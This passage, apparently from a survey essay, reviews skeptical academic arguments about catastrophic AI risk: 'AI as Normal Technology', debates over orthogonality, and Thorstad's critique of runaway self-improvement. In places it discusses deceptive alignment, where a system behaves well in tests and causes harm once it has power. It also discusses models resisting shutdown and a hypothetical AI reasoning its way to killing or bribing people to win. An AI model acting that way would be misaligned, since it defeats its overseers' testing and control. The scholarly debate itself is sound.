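The 2025 list also includes a paper on the opposite side. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future without a sudden machine takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and government, they write, it can weaken the means, such as voting, by which people control those systems. ICML accepted the paper as a poster, as it did the one by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. A 2026 title listed by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, also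 calls for caution, though not necessarily about catastrophe.

*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, comes closest to a dismissal among the 2026 abstracts. They dispute a finding by the research group METR that AI abilities have grown exponentially since 2019. When they fit an S-shaped curve to METR's data, the point where growth begins to slow has already passed. But they say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. Slower growth could still lead to dangerous systems, so the paper casts doubt on only one reason for expecting them soon.

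Other papers disagree about priorities. One of the 12 papers that ICML chose for talks in 2025 was *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. In 2026, *AI Researchers Must Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warned that a focus on superintelligence may not address the immediate challenges of military AI. Its authors, Ted Fujimoto and a colleague listed as Benz, do not think AI is safe, and they hope to learn from how arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past.

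ICML says controversial topics are welcome, so a well-argued dismissal would be eligible. The lists of accepted papers don't show whether anyone has submitted one.

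## "AI as Normal Technology" and the burden of proof

The most developed skeptical text by computer scientists is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a long essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, not at a machine learning conference. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor is a doctoral student there. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and compare its importance to that of electricity and the internet. They describe their aim as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", so they don't answer opposing arguments one by one.

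### From better models to a changed world

"AI as Normal Technology" begins with how long a technology takes to change society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and society slowly adapts to them. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before the benefits appeared in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

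This is good evidence that economies absorb new technology slowly, although the AI figures are from 2024. It is less relevant to deliberate harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) acknowledges that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything.

Next they distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think a capable system can cause a catastrophe only if it acquires power, and that people can prevent this. (The distinction gave The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan,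 its title.)

The confidence expressed in "AI as Normal Technology" rests partly on a prediction that people who use AI will keep up with AI working alone at most tasks that matter. For instance, the paper predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions, but the one about persuasion matters more for safety, because a system that could talk people into almost anything could talk them into giving it power.

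Narayanan and Kapoor also think ordinary engineering offers many ways to keep control of AI. Companies can audit systems, monitor them, install circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong, and give each one access only to what its task requires. Markets often reward this kind of care. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo is still operating, while Uber sold its less careful unit and Cruise lost its licence. They concede that social media turned out differently because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a news feed than a crash to a car.

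To show how control would work, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a good answer to stories about machines that take every instruction literally, but a weaker one to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it lying. But they cite research that found some deception in leading models, and they don't estimate how reliably anyone can detect it. If tests can't reveal deception, passing them is a poor reason to give a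 system more responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and browser warnings protect people better than restrictions on the model. Licences and bans on open models would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, so a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open releases, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They want policymakers to pursue these proposals cautiously and be ready to change course.

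### What they conclude about catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor write that accidents, misuse and misalignment all "have the potential to be catastrophic or existential", and they don't claim that catastrophic risk is negligible. They leave out military AI, which they agree is an area of concern, because it would need a separate analysis.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of its makers or users, by far the most speculative of the dangers it discusses. It uses "speculative" to mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle the question. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative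 in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to show whether a war will happen.

This definition concerns the kind of uncertainty, not the size of the risk. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike was speculative but still worth measuring. The essay also gives a median forecast without putting probabilities on the alternatives. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing most of humanity also expects survival as the median outcome, so the essay could be right about the median without refuting the 10% estimate.

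"AI as Normal Technology" argues for less attention to catastrophe because inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy are far more important if AI is normal technology. It opposes drastic restrictions on AI development but supports research on the risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By the definition used here, the paper is skeptical but not dismissive.

### Reviewers and critics

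The essay had more review than an op-ed. Narayanan and Kapoor thank the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the philosopher Seth Lazar and one anonymous peer reviewer for detailed comments during and after a Knight Institute workshop. Many others commented on drafts, including Ajeya Cotra, who has debated Narayanan on whether AI progress has a speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say whether the anonymous reviewer could have stopped publication, so it's unclear whether this was fully formal review.

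A reviewer later predicted in Jotwell, an online law journal, that "AI as normal technology" might become a catchphrase for legal scholars. The journal's full name is *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, so an unfavourable review was unlikely.

The harder criticism was published outside academic journals. Two weeks before the essay appeared, another group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon overtakes people at virtually every task. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He was surprised that they said so little about recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. He also doubted that humans are close to the limit at forecasting, since evolution did not select us for winning forecasting contests.

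Narayanan and Kapoor answered Alexander in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), but not point by point, because they thought he had mostly talked past them. On forecasting, they said that human ability comes from tools and training more than from biology, so the history of the brain doesn't set the limit. On self-improvement, they argued that a system can't remove outside obstacles, such as regulation and the need for real-world experience, by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

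They also described their thesis as "almost tautological" to those who share it, and said that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of it. Two months later, they named an outcome that would count against the thesis, even though these earlier statements make it sound immune to evidence.

The outcome appears in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with three authors of *AI 2027* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini organized and drafted. It uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if anyone develops and deploys such AI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. All five also agreed on the following points, among others:

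- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss.
- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

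The two sides still disagreed about whether external controls would work once AI became superhuman. *AI 2027* expects them to fail and therefore treats alignment as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep helping. Even so, few skeptics who dismiss the risk have signed a joint statement like this with their opponents, and it is good evidence that the two sides have engaged with each other's arguments.

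Other critics have attacked the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman argued in Prospect that AI is far more unknowable than the comparison with electricity suggests (*Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, 2025). *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated some of Alexander's points with another year of evidence. Watters objected to the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk about AI in education.

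The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow effects on jobs but not their account of safety. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that restrictions based on anticipated harm need stronger justification than restrictions based on harm that has already happened. They also thought that limiting access would gain a few months at most, because open models soon match the best closed ones. But they agreed that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that limiting access might help in the short run.

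Since then, recursive self-improvement has moved out of the footnotes. In his July ICML keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. In November he and Kapoor helped found the research organization STABL, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) listed the prospects of self-improvement first among the subjects on which society needs evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't abandoned the thesis, but they now say openly that it might fail if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which AI companies are trying to bring about.

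### An argument for rejecting the risk without a study

An earlier essay by the same two authors, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), raises the question of whether a skeptic must produce a reviewed paper at all. It argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways. An insurer can point to past accidents, a physicist can use a reliable model, and anyone else has to rely on personal judgment, perhaps backed by a good record. Nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened and nobody has a model of it, so any estimate of its probability rests on judgment.

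A forecaster's good record doesn't help much either in judging their estimates of rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably tell them apart. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate the probability of rare disasters without anyone noticing. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

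From here it is a short step to an argument that would excuse many dismissals from review:

1. Whoever asserts a risk must prove it.
2. The claims of catastrophic AI risk are untested, and perhaps no one could test them.
3. Therefore, anyone can reject those claims without producing a study.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't go this far, but they say that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". They argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI must justify their estimates. This is a reasonable principle for a law against open models, but it concerns who must persuade whom before the state acts. If those who want restrictions can't justify their estimates, that doesn't show that the risk is low.

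The burden also doesn't always fall on whoever raises the alarm. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. Others think the burden in AI has already moved. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) writes that "AI cannot do X" used to be a sensible default, but that people who still believe it should now have to explain why. That is plausible for abilities, because AI has repeatedly overcome supposed limits, but it applies only partly to catastrophe, which takes more than ability.

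The premise that the risk claims are untested is partly true. Nobody can run an experiment to test whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and some versions of the worry do seem unfalsifiable. If someone takes bad behaviour as proof that a system is dangerous and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, no behaviour could count as evidence of safety. Anyone who argues this way should say what would change their mind, such as a method of reading a system's internals that reliably exposed planted deceptions.

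But much of the case for the risk consists of smaller claims that researchers can investigate, including whether models deceive their testers and whether they resist being shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition of a speculative risk requires that research might resolve the uncertainty about it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on a popular technology podcast, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides in these interviews seldom disagreed about present facts. They differed mostly over forecasts and over what causes what, and evidence can bear on at least some of those differences. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the current state of the technology but not on how fast new abilities will arrive or whether people could recover from a failure.

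The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to the claim that AI will never cause a catastrophe, since only a catastrophe could decisively refute it. If being hard to test were enough to discredit predictions of catastrophe, it would also discredit this claim.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if "reject" meant withholding belief. A skeptic can withhold belief on the grounds that nobody has given her good reason to expect a catastrophe. She then has to explain what is wrong with her critics' reasons, and a blog post may be enough for that. But a probability close to zero is itself a forecast, and with no past cases and no model, one in a million is as hard to justify as one in ten.

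### What a very low number has to support

Decisions can depend on whether someone withholds belief or assigns a tiny probability. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, and a precaution would reduce its probability by a tenth. The same money spent elsewhere would save 10,000 lives for certain. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the precaution saves 0.1 × *p* × 1,000,000,000 lives on average.

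| Probability of catastrophe | Lives the precaution saves on average | Better use of the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | The precaution |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | Equal |
| 0.0001% | 100 | Something else |

A skeptic who calls this precaution a waste because the risk is negligible must be claiming that the probability is below 0.01%, or one in 10,000. She needs some reason to think it is that low, and the fact that nobody has convinced her of the risk isn't enough.

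She also has to allow for being wrong. Say she has an argument that the risk is zero, and she is 95% sure that it is sound. If it isn't, she would put the risk at 1%. Her overall estimate is then 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, which is five times the break-even figure. To reject the precaution because of her argument, she must be more than 99% sure of it. Very few arguments about future technology deserve that much confidence, and certainly not before capable critics have looked for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a similar point from Nick Bostrom and call it reasonable. He says that for unlikely disasters, the chance of error in the assessment often matters more than the assessment itself.

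The skeptic might answer that the 1% is made up. It is, but she can't replace it with zero for that reason.

### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

A well-known weakness of the calculation is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. If we also count the people who would never be born after an extinction, and put their number at a quadrillion (a million billion), the break-even probability for the same precaution falls from one in 10,000 to one in ten billion. Nobody can tell that probability from zero, so evidence no longer makes any difference. Someone could use the same calculation to demand money for defences against an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, as Richards and his co-authors did in *Noema*, and they think it strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

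They are right that this is a bad way to make policy. It is sensible to refuse to act on a probability whose only basis is that something can't be ruled out. That rule doesn't apply to larger estimates, such as the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such surveys record the fears of people who chose the field because they believed AI would change the world, and that averaging unfounded guesses doesn't make them well founded. This is a fair reason to distrust the 5%, but it leaves open what should replace it.

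Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus defends the use of probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the 2024 essay. She argues that they let people see who has forecast AI progress accurately, and that they work well alongside other tools such as scenario planning. This helps with questions that have answers in a few years, but it doesn't solve the problem of the trillion forecasts.

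The skeptics' best reply is to question the calculation's assumption that the precaution works. A precaution that is equally likely to lower the risk by a tenth or raise it by a tenth saves nobody on average, whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in two. Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument of this kind against nonproliferation, which they think concentrates power and leaves society unprepared when dangerous abilities spread anyway. A skeptic who argues this way can oppose a restriction without taking on the burden of proving that the risk is near zero.

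In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence consists mainly of analogies, such as the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many machines ran the same software. The analogy is reasonable, but it can't show that the dangers of concentration outweigh those of wide access. Their case is stronger for measures that would help whether the risk is high or low, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

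Narayanan and Kapoor also exempt low estimates from the scrutiny they demand of high ones. They say it would become important to examine underestimates if, "in some strange future world", people used them to call for restrictions. But people already use low estimates to argue against restrictions, and a decision not to regulate can also be a harmful mistake. If a senator voted based on Ng's testimony that the warnings are science fiction, the vote would depend on a forecast no better supported than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor criticize. They ask forecasters to explain their process and the evidence they considered, and a forecaster who says "almost zero" can do that too.

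## Two philosophy papers on machine goals and runaway self-improvement

Philosophers have published two skeptical arguments about AI risk in peer-reviewed journals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticize how the risk argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. David Thorstad doubts that machines could improve themselves at a runaway pace.

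### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon criticize an argument that combines the orthogonality thesis with what they call the singularity claim, which holds that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

They think both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a higher level. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. An argument is invalid if a key term changes meaning between its premises.

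The argument would work if one meaning of "intelligence" fit both premises, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning. If the word means general intelligence throughout, they argue, the orthogonality thesis is doubtful, because a generally intelligent agent can think about its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could start to wonder why, and stop. A machine that far exceeds people in every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

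Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. A Go program becomes dangerous only if it can step back from the problem it was given and work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, or that a bribe might be easier than a good move. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think like the general would not also ask whether winning matters.

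Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, the program can conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no principled reason why it could reach the first conclusion but not the second.

They also consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. They reply that people who warn of AI risk haven't stated or defended this assumption. The second is that a machine might recognise what is right without being motivated to do it. They accept that this is possible, but say it would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

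### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that all intelligence is instrumental, so both premises can use the same meaning of "intelligence". He can't think of any mental ability that doesn't serve some goal.

On this view, AlphaGo+++ can consider every thought that Müller and Cannon list, but considering a claim is different from accepting it. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it rejects the idea because it is intelligent. If it values only winning at Go, then the claim that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, is false by its standard of "bad".

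Häggström expects such a machine to think about its goals sometimes but rarely change them. Suppose a machine that wants to make paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. There are exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and promise a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

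The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why the machine couldn't realize that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this never had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have such a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

He also sets out what would have to be true for his argument to fail, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe. If the true morality requires maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence would have a moral reason to replace human brains with something that produces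 more pleasure per kilogram.

### Which premise carries the dispute

Müller, Cannon and Häggström agree that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, so their dispute is about the orthogonality thesis. Häggström's definition removes the double meaning, but it can't show that a machine with a broad understanding of the world would keep a bad goal. *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier defence of the thesis, explicitly makes this choice of words, treating "intelligent" as a synonym for "efficient". Someone can accept the definition and still ask whether efficiency on that scale brings moral understanding, and whether that understanding would change what the machine does.

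Müller and Cannon cite as evidence that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. People also do things they know to be wrong. Human experience therefore suggests that reflection can change a goal, but not that it reliably does. The risk argument requires only that some very capable systems keep harmful goals. Language models can already write out every moral thought on the AlphaGo+++ list when asked. Safety depends on whether such thoughts govern what a system does, which researchers can test to some extent.

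The orthogonality thesis holds that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but it doesn't give the probability of any combination, a weakness that neither side discusses much. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out how easily readers slide from the thesis to the claim that all combinations are about equally likely. Häggström concludes from his argument only that the risk is above zero. He puts it at roughly 10% over the next hundred years, but he relies on one of his books for that figure.

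Müller and Cannon's paper got plenty of criticism. They thank reviewers for the journals *Analysis* and *Ratio*, and Häggström for comments on a draft. Häggström in turn thanks Müller for comments on his reply. After publication, Cannon sought out critics, as few skeptics have done. He described the argument in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk. He hoped they would catch mistakes that he and Müller had missed.

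If Müller and Cannon are right, existential risk does not follow directly from the claim that any goal is possible. Carlsmith's case still stands, because it depends on how hard it is to build safe systems, not on whether every goal is possible. Müller and Cannon do not dismiss the risk.

### Twenty-six commentaries on the singularity

The idea of runaway self-improvement received unusually open review long before Thorstad's paper. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* arguing that there will be superintelligent machines within centuries unless something prevents it. The journal later published a symposium of 26 commentaries on the article, along with his reply.

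In his reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counts nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the commentators, along with an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and others. By his rough tally, four articles wholeheartedly predicted a singularity, eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly skeptical, and seven were wholeheartedly skeptical. The last group included articles by two of the AI researchers, Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott.

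Chalmers had numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument failed:

1. There will be AI at the human level, within centuries.
2. If there is, there will be AI above the human level, within decades.
3. If there is, there will be AI as far above the smartest people as people are above mice, again within decades.

Each premise has an exception for "defeaters", such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a machine with no interest in building a successor.

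Only three of the seven wholehearted skeptics engaged with the premises in detail. Others said AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, for instance, thought it would lack understanding. Chalmers replied that the argument would work just as well if readers replaced "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout.

McDermott objected that each generation of machines might improve by less than the one before, so that progress approaches a limit, as Walsh later argued. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every step to be at least a certain minimum size, so McDermott needed to attack the claim that steps of that size would continue. Chalmers bases that claim on his proportionality thesis: if a designer becomes more intelligent, the systems it can design become more intelligent by at least as much. He admitted that his whole argument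 might depend largely on this thesis, and called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had concentrated on it.

Chalmers also decided that one of his arguments for expecting human-level AI should have only a secondary role. He had reasoned that evolution produced intelligence, so artificial evolution might too. He changed the argument's role after several commentators suggested that evolution had needed enormous complexity, or extraordinary luck that we can't notice because we are its result. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" trains still better teachers and sets off a teaching explosion. He thought that anyone who found this absurd should check whether the argument about machines has the same flaw.

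Two commentators came close to saying the subject isn't worth attention. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be less important than another and still be important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. Ng, Etzioni and other skeptics had made similar points about priorities in places where no reply would be published alongside them.

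The format doesn't guarantee that commentators will address the main point. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan wrote about whether a machine might escape the human habit of dividing the world into subject and object, which is interesting but has little to do with how fast machines might improve. But because Chalmers numbered his premises and answered nearly every commentator, readers could see which premise nobody had tested.

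### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad tested it more than a decade later. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons:

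1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs, after adjusting for inflation, and by the 2000s it produced less than one.
3. A single bottleneck can hold everything up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster.
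4. Resources and the laws of physics set limits. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
5. Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only steady, linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

The demand for extraordinary evidence assigns the burden of proof but isn't itself evidence about machines. The evidence that ideas become harder to find is a much better argument. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the period, and companies made up the difference with far more money and staff. Thorstad anticipates the reply that AI researchers would be better than human ones. He says that ideas become harder to find because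 of the nature of the problem, so this would happen whoever did the research.

Thorstad's claim about slow gains in intelligence depends heavily on how intelligence is measured. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore has exponentially rising odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, is an obvious candidate, though *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and criticizes its estimation method. Even if METR is right, the time horizon grows exponentially in minutes but linearly in the logarithm of minutes, and nobody has shown which is the better scale for intelligence.

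Thorstad revised *Against the singularity hypothesis* between its first version and publication. In the working paper, written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad (2022) said that the hypothesis rests on "implausible growth assumptions". The published abstract calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. A referee also pressed him to discuss scaling laws, the formulas that describe how a model's errors fall as developers add data and computing power. He added a note arguing that these laws fall well short of explosive growth. The paper doesn't show who prompted the milder abstract, but the note on scaling laws is a clear case of review leading a skeptic to add an argument he had left out.

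### Chalmers, Bostrom and the growth equation

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with one example. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, he wrote, but Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example describes one moment near the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis holds through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and didn't invent a computer. Both objections are sound. However, Chalmers allowed decades for each step after human-level AI, so his argument requires less rapid improvement than Bostrom's.

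Bostrom gives a more detailed argument in his book *Superintelligence*. He proposes that intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort needed for each unit of improvement), and gives several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Thorstad accepts that some of the developments he cites could happen, such as training on more data or running on faster chips, but sees no reason to expect an explosion from them. Other reasons, such as the suggestion that one clever insight into software could be enough, seem to him to restate the hypothesis.

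A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let *I* be a machine's level of intelligence, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*k*.

The left side is how fast *I* is growing. The exponent *k* sets how much a more intelligent machine speeds up its own improvement, after allowing for the work getting harder. One unit of time is how long *I* would take to double if it kept growing at its starting speed.

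| *k* | Level at time *t* | Kind of growth | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | Quadratic | 4.3 | 61.2 |
| 1 | e^*t* | Exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | Hyperbolic | 0.9 | 0.999 |

With *k* = 2, the level becomes infinite at *t* = 1. No real machine can reach an infinite level, so the equation must stop applying before then, but by *t* = 0.999 the machine is already at a thousand times its starting level.

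In Bostrom's terms, suppose a machine twice as intelligent puts in twice as much effort. If each improvement stays equally hard, *k* = 1. To get *k* = 2, improvements must become easier in proportion to the machine's intelligence. If they become harder, *k* falls below 1. For example, if a machine 100 times as intelligent finds each improvement 10 times as hard, *k* = 0.5.

Bostrom argues for the explosive case from history. He supposes that machines have been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement has been getting easier. His growth model based on this assumption reaches a thousandfold gain in 17.9 months and infinity in 18. Thorstad replies that effort wasn't constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in chip research productivity shows, and that capacity in the relevant sense didn't double. Transistors per chip rose 33 million times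 in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is probably the best argument in his paper, because it removes the historical evidence for *k* = 2 and suggests that improvement was getting harder.

Even with a low *k*, growth could be fast, because the equation doesn't fix the length of the table's time units. Exponential growth reaches 1,000 in about seven years if a unit is a year, and quadratic growth reaches it in about five years if a unit is a month. A machine could become far more capable than people in a few years without an explosion in the mathematical sense, and a government would have little time to respond in either case.

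### Replies to Thorstad

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought make much the same point in *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning progress and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate.

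Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced the paper on social media in July 2025. In June, he had asked there for recent quotations from philosophers or machine learning researchers who doubted the hypothesis, adding "The more well known the person, the better!" He evidently expected to find at least some current skepticism in quotable remarks.

Kirk-Giannini shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum before any journal had published it. One reader questioned its assumption that a thousand copies of an AI researcher do a thousand times the work of one. The reader argued that the copies would share the same blind spots, and that science depends on people who disagree. Kirk-Giannini answered that a lab that hires more people must eventually accept less talented ones, whereas every copy of a brilliant researcher is just as brilliant. Both effects are real, and which one is larger directly affects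 *k*. The same reader found that the paper gave 0.082 as the low end of a range for an important growth parameter, when the source had 0.82. Kirk-Giannini agreed and promised to correct it. Journal referees seldom check every number, so they could easily miss a tenfold error like this.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is more favorable to Thorstad and the other philosophical critics. It concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly and by enough to matter for safety.

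Thorstad's case against Bostrom's timescale of minutes, days or months for runaway self-improvement remains strong after the replies. The replies also show that he mainly argues against an extreme version of the idea, and that people can worry about a milder version for almost the same reasons.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

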